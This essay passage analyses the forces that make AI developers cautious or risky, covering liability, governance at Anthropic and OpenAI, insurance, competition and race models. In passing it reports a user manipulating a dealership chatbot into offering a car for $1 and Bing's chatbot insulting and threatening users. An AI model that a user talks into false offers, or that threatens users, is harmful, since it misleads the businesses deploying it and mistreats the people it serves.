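Limited liability makes owners less cautious, because if the company goes bankrupt, others bear the losses it can't cover. If a start-up worth only $50 million built the autonomous invoice agent, its owners could gain $300 million but lose at most $50 million. Risk-neutral owners would prefer the autonomous agent to the limited one as long as the chance of an accident was below 57 per cent, compared with 25 per cent at a company that could pay for the accident in full.

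Share options can also encourage staff to take risks. Suppose an employee has an option to buy shares at $100, which is also their current price, and a risky release has an even chance of moving the price to $150 or $50. On average, a shareholder gains nothing. The employee gains $50 a share if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls, because they don't have to use the option. People who own ordinary shares lose money when the price falls, so those with most of their wealth in one company's shares may become more cautious than its other owners.

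It can be hard to tell whether such incentives encourage or discourage risk-taking, as the case of Anthropic's seven co-founders shows. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each holds between 241 and 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the $83 a share that investors paid when the company went public in November 2026. Having so much wealth in one company gives them a reason to be cautious, and restrictions on selling, which can last up to a year, strengthen that reason. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. People who plan to give money away have less reason to be risk-averse about it than people who plan to spend it on themselves, because the tenth billion donated may do almost as much good as the first.

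Managers may also take more risk when results fall short of a target. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980) tested this on managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. In a typical question, the manager chose between a sure loss of $2 million for the company and an even chance of losing $4 million or nothing. The target was to break even, so only the gamble offered a chance of reaching it. Of the 224 managers whose attitudes the researchers could measure, 71 per cent were risk-seeking when facing such losses.

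The researchers then told 75 of the managers that a loss of $20 million could bankrupt the company. When the choices included a loss that large, the number who were risk-averse rose from 34 to 48, though the choices were hypothetical and the managers were not a random sample. A developer that is behind its rivals might similarly gamble on an early release, but become cautious again if a failure could destroy it. March and Shapira also found that managers' decisions depend heavily on which performance target they focus on. For an AI developer, that target may come from promises to investors or from its spending. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

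A cautious manager may approve a dangerous project by underestimating the danger. Kahneman and Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace excessive caution and excessive optimism to the same habit of treating each problem as unique. This habit makes people too timid because they overlook how gains and losses average out over many gambles, and it makes their forecasts too hopeful because they ignore how often similar plans have failed. A manager who tolerates at most an 18 per cent chance of failure will still approve a project with a 40 per cent chance of failure if the forecast puts it at 10 per cent.

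### Who sets the attitude at AI developers

None of these studies was about AI developers, and the large surveys used questions about imaginary investments. They also measured fear of financial loss, which is different from concern for safety. A manager who dreads missing a revenue target may release an unsafe agent to meet it, while one who cares little about profit may hold the agent back because it could hurt people. The management studies can suggest where an AI developer's caution might come from, but not how cautious the developer is about harm.

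The leaders' own statements address harm directly but don't always express risk aversion. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development. He believed that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A risk-neutral person could accept this argument for the value of waiting.

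The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, this would rule out any model with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that month, used a less absolute standard. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI "to an acceptable level".

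People's beliefs about risk affect what a company does only if they have power over its decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others and a stated public purpose. It has warned investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. This legal form allows directors to give up profit to protect outsiders, but it sets no rule for how much to give up or how to weigh a small chance of disaster.

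At Anthropic, four of the seven directors who make that judgement are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release that Amodei favoured, the trustees would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule him. The trust is therefore better placed to influence the company's general attitude than to block a particular model. Its trustees may lean towards caution, since they would share the blame for a disaster but earn nothing from a success.

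Anthropic had already announced the trust's design when OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had more power than the trust, dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). A board that fears destroying the company may be reluctant to use its strongest powers, even when it is worried about a release.

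OpenAI's directors have more direct control over releases. A safety and security committee, led by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, has the final say on new models, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Christiano sits on this committee. The foundation controls OpenAI's business, which is also a public benefit corporation, and owns about a quarter of its shares. Critics doubt that the foundation's directors are independent enough to put safety before profit. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company, all but two of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business.

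The wording of a mission statement is weaker evidence of a company's attitude to risk. In its 2023 mission statement, OpenAI aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", but a tax filing released in November 2025 left out "safely", as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports. The change coincided with OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional business. The deletion could reflect a change of priorities, but it is not enough to show that the company now tolerates more risk.

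Founders can also protect a company's attitude to risk from its other shareholders. Anthropic's co-founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. This majority lets them outvote shareholders who want the company to take more risk for profit, but also those who want more caution. At Meta, which develops AI models alongside its social networks, some shareholders wanted more caution than management did. Management resisted shareholder activists' proposals on children's safety for years, and The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue.

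Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its losses fall on the shareholders who also own Google's search and advertising business. Alphabet can survive failures that would bankrupt a start-up, so it has a reason to be risk-neutral about modest projects. But it also has far more to lose than a start-up from a large accident, because limited liability protects its shareholders only after the whole group's wealth is gone.

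Staff influence a company's attitude to risk by deciding where to work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have at times departed from their rivals' practice to pursue their own vision of AI safety. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and returned to its board five years later. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development. Such a resignation may alert the public, but it also removes a cautious person from the company. If six members of an 11-person committee oppose a release and two of them resign, the remaining members favour it by five to four.

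A departure from a safety team does not by itself show that a company has become less cautious, since people leave for other reasons too. When OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, the company put its safety staff under an executive who also oversees research. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give them a say earlier in model development. But staff who answer to a head of research may find it harder to report a danger that would delay a launch.

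The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If such a team loses its independence, the people who decide on releases may receive lower estimates of the danger and become less cautious, even if their attitude to risk has not changed.

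## How liability and reputation make developers cautious

Courts, customers and the press can make a developer more cautious than its owners and managers would otherwise choose, because they penalize it for the harm its agents do. Nobody can sue it for not releasing an agent that would have done good. A supplier who goes bankrupt because an agent paid the wrong account knows about the loss and can find out which company built the agent, but a business that a better agent would have saved from bankruptcy will probably never know that anyone could have built one.

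Legal research cited by Clatterbuck and colleagues finds that people are more likely to be entitled to compensation for an actual loss than for a missed gain, even when the gain is easy to identify. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes an experiment in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. It also cites an argument that juries see the harm a medical device did to one person but not its benefits to everyone else.

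This can change what a developer builds. In the invoice example, a developer that counted the suppliers' losses but not the users' gains chose the limited agent, although the autonomous one was worth more on average to everyone combined. A law that made the developer compensate suppliers in full would lead even a risk-neutral developer to make the same choice. The developer could capture some of the users' gains by charging them more, but only if competitors didn't undercut its price.

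### From an agent's action to a cost

When an agent does harm, responsibility may fall on the developer, on the user who gave the instructions, or on a deployer, a business that uses the developer's model to serve its own customers. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it might fall on nobody, because people do not control what an autonomous machine does and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Clatterbuck and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating an agent's actions as joint work, an idea they take from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. In Nyholm's example, a child holds the gun in a bank robbery while an adult supervises, and the adult bears most of the responsibility even though the child does most of the work.

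A developer can change who is responsible for an AI system's actions by changing who supervises the system. Nyholm compares two car crashes from 2016. In one, a self-driving Tesla hit a truck. Nyholm assumes that the person in the car had been told to supervise it, so it could make sense to hold that person accountable. In the other, a Google self-driving car hit a bus. The passenger had no way to supervise the car, but Google's staff were monitoring its performance, and Google accepted some of the responsibility.

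Courts ask whether the developer or the user intended the action, could have foreseen it and could have prevented it. The likely answers help a developer estimate the expected cost of an accident. Suppose a feature has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 million of harm, the victims have an even chance of winning in court, and the developer would have to pay 60 per cent of the damages. The expected harm is $500,000, but the developer's expected cost is $150,000 in damages, plus legal fees and lost sales. The developer can lower that cost by making the feature safer, but also by making victims less likely to win or by moving more of the blame to the user.

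### Air Canada and the one-dollar Chevrolet

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on the same site that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

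In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

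Few people would spend 15 months pursuing about C$650, as Moffatt did. If the chatbot had cost 1,000 customers the same amount and 20 had claimed, the airline would have paid about C$13,000 in damages for about C$650,000 in losses. Liability may therefore do little to prevent small losses, even when many customers suffer them. The tribunal also ordered the airline to pay, not whoever built the chatbot. A developer loses money in such a case only if the deployer recovers the damages from the developer or switches to another developer.

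Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe a case in which a user manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering a new car for $1. The dealership did not have to honour the offer, and Fullpath, the company that designed the chatbot, took responsibility for the flaw. Moffatt had spent money relying on a plausible answer, whereas nobody could reasonably think a dealer meant to sell a new car for a dollar. The Chevrolet dispute apparently never reached a court, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives developers a reason to worry more about believable mistakes than about absurd ones that users have to provoke.

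An absurd mistake can damage a company's reputation whether or not anyone can sue over it. Early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot received insults and threats, which brought the company bad publicity. Fear of such embarrassment also made Google more cautious in 2022. Measures that protect a company from lawsuits can also harm its reputation. Clatterbuck and colleagues think Air Canada could probably have avoided liability by warning customers that its chatbot might be wrong, but such warnings make customers trust a product less. That loss of trust matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a traveller can check a chatbot's answer, while a business that lets an agent pay its bills has to trust it.

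### The Uber crash

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and to rely on the human operator instead. It had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo collision warning and emergency braking. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

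Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had reason to know that operators' attention could lapse, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it occasionally checked video from inside the cars and caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB describes this kind of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

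The agency concluded that the probable cause was the operator's inattention, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators had contributed. The agency does not assign legal blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

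Criminal liability therefore fell on the supervisor, although she had not chosen to work alone or to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking. Uber faced other consequences. FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* notes that the company reportedly settled with Herzberg's family. Uber also lost its permission to test in Arizona and kept its test cars off public roads for nine months. When it resumed testing, it put two people in each car again, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and drove no faster than 25 miles per hour. In a simulation of the crash, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

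A similar problem could arise if an agent asks an employee to approve hundreds of payments a day, because the employee will eventually stop reading them closely. If a wrong payment goes through, the developer can point out that a person approved it, but the approval hasn't helped the supplier.

### Current law in the EU and the US

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to recover money from developers, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company cannot escape this liability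 by contract, but it can defend itself by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. It could therefore add a lot to the expected cost of an agent that controls a car or gives medical treatment, but would add little for one that pays invoices, since a supplier bankrupted by a missed payment has suffered only a financial loss.

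In the United States, liability for defective products comes mainly from state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defense much like Air Canada's. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. This raises a developer's chance of losing in court, though the developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

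### Whether liability deters dangerous products or useful ones

The best evidence on how liability affects new products comes from medical devices. In the late 1980s, widespread problems emerged with jaw implants, and their leading maker, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Other suppliers feared similar lawsuits, and a growing number stopped selling materials to implant makers.

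Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared US patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which the lawsuits concerned. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. The researchers estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

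The suppliers could have withdrawn even if they were risk-neutral. If a company earns $1 million a year from implant makers and has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $200 million lawsuit, its expected loss is $2 million a year, twice its earnings from them. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to many industries could refuse to serve hospitals for the same reason. Galasso and Luo suggest AI as a field where this could happen. Many of the businesses that build on a large supplier's product are start-ups, and if they go bankrupt, the supplier is the only party left worth suing.

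Research on malpractice, however, found that liability can encourage innovation. Some US states capped the damages that injured patients could receive for pain and suffering. Patenting of medical instruments was about 14 per cent lower where these caps applied, according to a summary that Galasso and Luo wrote for the Cato Institute. They argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make treatment safer, so reducing that fear also reduced demand for the devices. Their paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), reports that the effect was strongest in the fields where patients were most likely to sue.

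Their 2024 study followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020 to see how they responded to being sued. During a mass lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant became about 40 per cent less likely to seek approval for new products in the category concerned. Its rivals in that category slowed down about half as much. The companies did not slow down in other categories or file fewer patents, and the flow of new products recovered around the second year after the lawsuit ended. Devices introduced during and after a lawsuit also had fewer reports of deaths and injuries, although the researchers did not know how often doctors used them.

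The delay sometimes had causes other than the time needed to make a device safer. Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the victims' lawyers may use the change as evidence that the original was defective. A developer facing a lawsuit over its agent might hesitate to fix it for the same reason. Liability can also encourage secrecy. Lawsuits became more likely as the number of publicly reported problems with a device rose, but problems recorded in a database that the regulator kept from the public had no such effect.

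Bad publicity can also lead to safer products. Galasso and Luo cite their earlier finding that press coverage of radiation accidents with CT scanners led the whole industry to innovate more, particularly in features that reduced the danger.

On this evidence, liability usually moves companies towards safer products rather than stopping them from innovating. Liability is most likely to keep useful products off the market when the company that would have to pay damages earns little from them. Galasso and Luo give a similar explanation of why vaccine makers left the market in the 1970s and 1980s. But these studies mostly cover one industry in one country, where a regulator reviews the riskiest products before anyone can sell them. An AI agent usually reaches its users without such a review, so its safety depends more on lawsuits.

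### Losses larger than the company

Because bankruptcy limits a company's losses, it also weakens liability. Suppose the developer of the autonomous invoice agent could cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent by adding a safeguard that costs 55. An accident costs the developer and the suppliers 2,500 in total. A developer able to pay that in full would earn 20 on average without the safeguard and 105 with it. The limited agent earns only 100, so the developer would build the autonomous agent with the safeguard. In this case, liability makes the agent safer without sacrificing its benefits.

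A developer worth only 700 can lose no more than that. It would earn 200 on average without the safeguard and 195 with it, so it leaves the safeguard out. If the accident happens, other people bear the remaining 1,800.

This weakness is greatest for the worst accidents. For a developer worth $10 billion, a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm has an expected cost to the company of $10 million. So does a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, because the developer can lose only its $10 billion. The expected harm to the world is 100 times greater in the second case. Concern for its reputation does not make up the difference, because a bankrupt company has no future sales to lose. A developer guided only by its own costs would therefore spend too little on preventing catastrophes compared with ordinary accidents.

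### Insurance and indemnities

Insurance can pay victims more than the developer owns, and an insurer that charges more for dangerous agents gives developers a reason to make their agents safer. Insurance can also change what a risk-averse developer builds. Counting only its own payoffs, the developer with a risk tolerance of 250 valued the autonomous agent at −2 and built the limited one. If an insurer covers the loss of 500 for a premium of 60, the autonomous agent's certainty equivalent rises to 188 and the developer builds it. The premium is 10 more than the expected payout, so the policy lowers expected profit by 10 and a risk-neutral developer would not buy it.

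Insurers have been withdrawing from this role. They used to cover many AI losses through policies that did not mention AI, as the law firm Fenwick explains. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, writes LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*

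The insurer W. R. Berkley has an exclusion that removes cover for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. It applies to professional liability policies and to those that protect a company's directors, so the people who approve a release may be risking their own money. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may still cover business interruption, such as when a failed logistics platform disrupts a supply chain.

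The exclusions affect deployers as well as developers. A hospital without cover may refuse to use an autonomous agent, or insist that the developer pay for any accident. Developers are also likely to respond differently to losing insurance. A risk-averse company with a lot to lose may hold its agent back, while a start-up with few assets may release its agent anyway, leaving anyone the agent harms without an insurer to pay them.

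Developers can take on their customers' risk by offering an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs. Clatterbuck and colleagues praise Google for promising to assume the legal risk if users of its Duet AI tool faced copyright claims. Adobe, Microsoft and IBM made similar promises. But these promises cover what a model writes or draws, and would not help a business whose agent had paid the wrong supplier. An indemnity for an agent's actions would give the developer a strong reason to prevent mistakes. It would also shift losses from customers to the developer, and a risk-averse developer might prefer not to sell the agent at all.

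## How competition and revenue weaken or reward caution

If a developer refuses to sell an agent and a competitor sells one, the developer loses customers, and the accidents it feared may happen anyway. Competition can therefore change a developer's decision even when its attitude to risk and its estimate of the danger stay the same.

### Google and LaMDA

In 2022 Google let the public try its chatbot, LaMDA, only in a few structured demonstrations, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and it quickly became popular. At a staff meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, cited the "reputational risk" of such a system, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot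 competitor to ChatGPT* (2022). They worried that it would give convincing but wrong answers. CNBC, which first reported the meeting, quoted Dean as saying that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup".

A risk-neutral company could have made the same choice, because the same mistake would have harmed Google more than OpenAI. Wrong answers from LaMDA might have made people doubt Google's search results, whereas OpenAI had no search engine to protect.

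Google may also have been protecting its revenue. It earns money when people click on advertisements next to search results, and TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* points out that advertisements fit awkwardly into a conversation. If this was the main reason, Google would have held back its chatbot LaMDA even if LaMDA had never made a mistake.

On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. Chatbots still made mistakes and still had no obvious place for advertisements. The main change was the competition, which fits both explanations. Suppose a chatbot would earn Google 30 but take 40 from its search revenue. Google would lose 10 by releasing it first. Once a rival's chatbot is taking those searches, Google loses the 40 whatever it does, so it is better off releasing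 its own. Releasing after a rival also makes a chatbot's mistakes less damaging to Google's reputation. TheWrap predicted that ChatGPT would draw the early criticism and make people sceptical of chatbots.

Google waited and was still embarrassed when its promotional material for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day, though investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft, which had presented its new Bing chatbot the day before. A company that waits and then hurries can lose its lead and still make the mistakes it was waiting to avoid. Google stayed in the market despite the delay, however. In 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead among paid models for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

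### Racing to be first

A developer may skip a test just because a rival might launch first. In the invoice example, testing the autonomous agent before release was worth 260 to a risk-neutral developer, compared with 220 for releasing it at once. But if there is more than a 29 per cent chance that a rival will launch a similar agent during the test and halve the developer's earnings, the developer does better to release the agent untested.

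Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model an extreme version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

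Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore prefers to overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its own safety to

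s = Δ / e

unless Δ/e is 1 or more, in which case it can be completely safe.

| Leader's advantage Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

If two teams are equally able, the less careful one wins, so both end up taking no care at all, even if each only slightly prefers its own victory. Adding teams makes a close race more likely. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second-best by an average of 1/3 with two teams, but only 1/6 with five.

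More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about their abilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and abilities spread as before. If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, both take full care, because the added risk of disaster would outweigh the better chance of winning. If both know both abilities, the average chance of disaster is 42 per cent. Published test scores, which help customers choose between models, may therefore also encourage developers to cut corners when the scores are close.

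These teams are risk-neutral. A risk-averse team would value the middle outcome, a rival's safe win, more highly relative to the gamble of trying to win itself. If each team's utility is the square root of the values above, an enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.29 among risk-neutral teams. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 66 per cent, a much smaller reduction than a larger lead would bring.

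Risk aversion can even encourage racing if each side distrusts the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the US and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each country should prefer joint restraint because a race would be so dangerous, but neither wants to hold back alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each side values joint restraint at 10, racing alone at 7, a race between both at 4 and holding back alone at 0. A risk-neutral side holds back if it thinks the other is more than 57 per cent likely to do so. A side that is risk-averse in Buchak's sense, with r(p) = p², needs to be 76 per cent sure, because it gives more weight to the possibility of holding back alone. In this situation, mutual inspections could do more for safety than greater risk aversion.

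### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers can release a harmful agent even if they all want only what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of whether it would do good. Only one of them has to act, so whether the action is taken depends on the most optimistic estimate.

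Suppose an agent would do 100 units more harm than good. Each developer's estimate of this net effect is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 100 units. A single developer would wrongly think the agent beneficial 16 per cent of the time. With five developers whose errors are independent, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one makes this mistake and releases the agent.

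A developer can correct for this by asking what it should believe if it turns out to be the only one in favour of release. If each of the five released the agent only when its own estimate was above 83, the chance of a harmful release would fall back to 16 per cent. An agent that would actually do 100 more good than harm would still have a 98 per cent chance of being released by at least one of them. The developers could also share their estimates and act on the average, though competing companies have reasons to keep such information secret.

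Giving every developer a veto would cause the opposite mistake. If all five had to agree, the developer with the most pessimistic estimate would decide, and the group would block the beneficial agent 58 per cent of the time.

The curse is weaker when developers make the same errors, which seems likely when they use similar tests and read the same research. If all five errors were identical, the chance of a harmful release would be 16 per cent, as with a single developer. Competition adds to the problem because one company's release gives the others a reason to follow, even if they still think the agent is harmful. Differences in risk attitude have a similar effect to differences in estimates, since even if all five agree on the odds, the least risk-averse releases first.

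### Revenue, computing contracts and shareholders

A real developer has customers and bills while it competes, whereas the race model treats winning as a single prize. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a page by the investment firm InterCapital. Moran reports that Anthropic's total revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

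More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. Openly available models were about four months behind the paid ones, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September. If a developer delays its next model by several months, its current one may therefore have to compete with much cheaper alternatives. But the 80 per cent figure overstates the revenue a delay would lose, because many customers would keep using the older model if there were no newer one.

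Computing contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Its agreements with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). At that rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI more than $4 billion during a six-week delay. Not all of that money would be lost, because Anthropic could still use the computers for safety research or existing customers.

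Fixed bills can reverse the effect of fearing bankruptcy. Suppose the developer of the invoice agents owes 250 for computing and has no other money. The limited agent earns a sure 100, so releasing it now guarantees bankruptcy, while releasing the autonomous one gives the developer a 90 per cent chance of survival. The more the developer fears bankruptcy, the more it will want to release the autonomous agent.

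Anthropic can afford to delay a model. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. That payment is slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. But its total commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so it has planned for revenue to grow a great deal.

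A stock market listing gives a developer more money to survive a delay, but also more shareholders who may object to one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised in a message to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and said it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The founders hold a majority of the votes, which makes this promise more credible than it would be at most listed companies. But a lower share price would still reduce the value of employees' shares and make raising money more expensive.

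In its prospectus for potential investors, Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't take similar measures. It also said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to pay for a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

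Such warnings are weak evidence of a cautious attitude, because they also help protect the company from lawsuits by its investors. John Coffee, an expert in securities law, told Hindustan Times (*Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*) that disclosing the risks limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if a disaster occurs. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus.

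OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 is similarly ambiguous. Altman said events in AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public", but Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI had previously indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

### When caution pays

Caution can also bring in money. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). This is plausible for agents, since a company probably won't let an agent pay its bills without trusting it to follow instructions. InterCapital cites surveys in which Claude had 42 to 54 per cent of businesses' coding work, compared with about 21 per cent for OpenAI. But customers may have chosen Claude because it wrote better code, so these figures don't measure how much they would pay for safety.

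A reputation for caution may also help with recruitment. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. In an essay quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He calls this kind of competition a "race to the top".

Suppose that, in the race model, a team regains half the speed it loses to safety because safety attracts customers and staff. Its score is then c − s/2, and the leader's safety doubles to 2Δ/e. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Rewards for caution reduce the pressure to cut corners, but in a close race they would have to offset most of the lost speed to remove that pressure.

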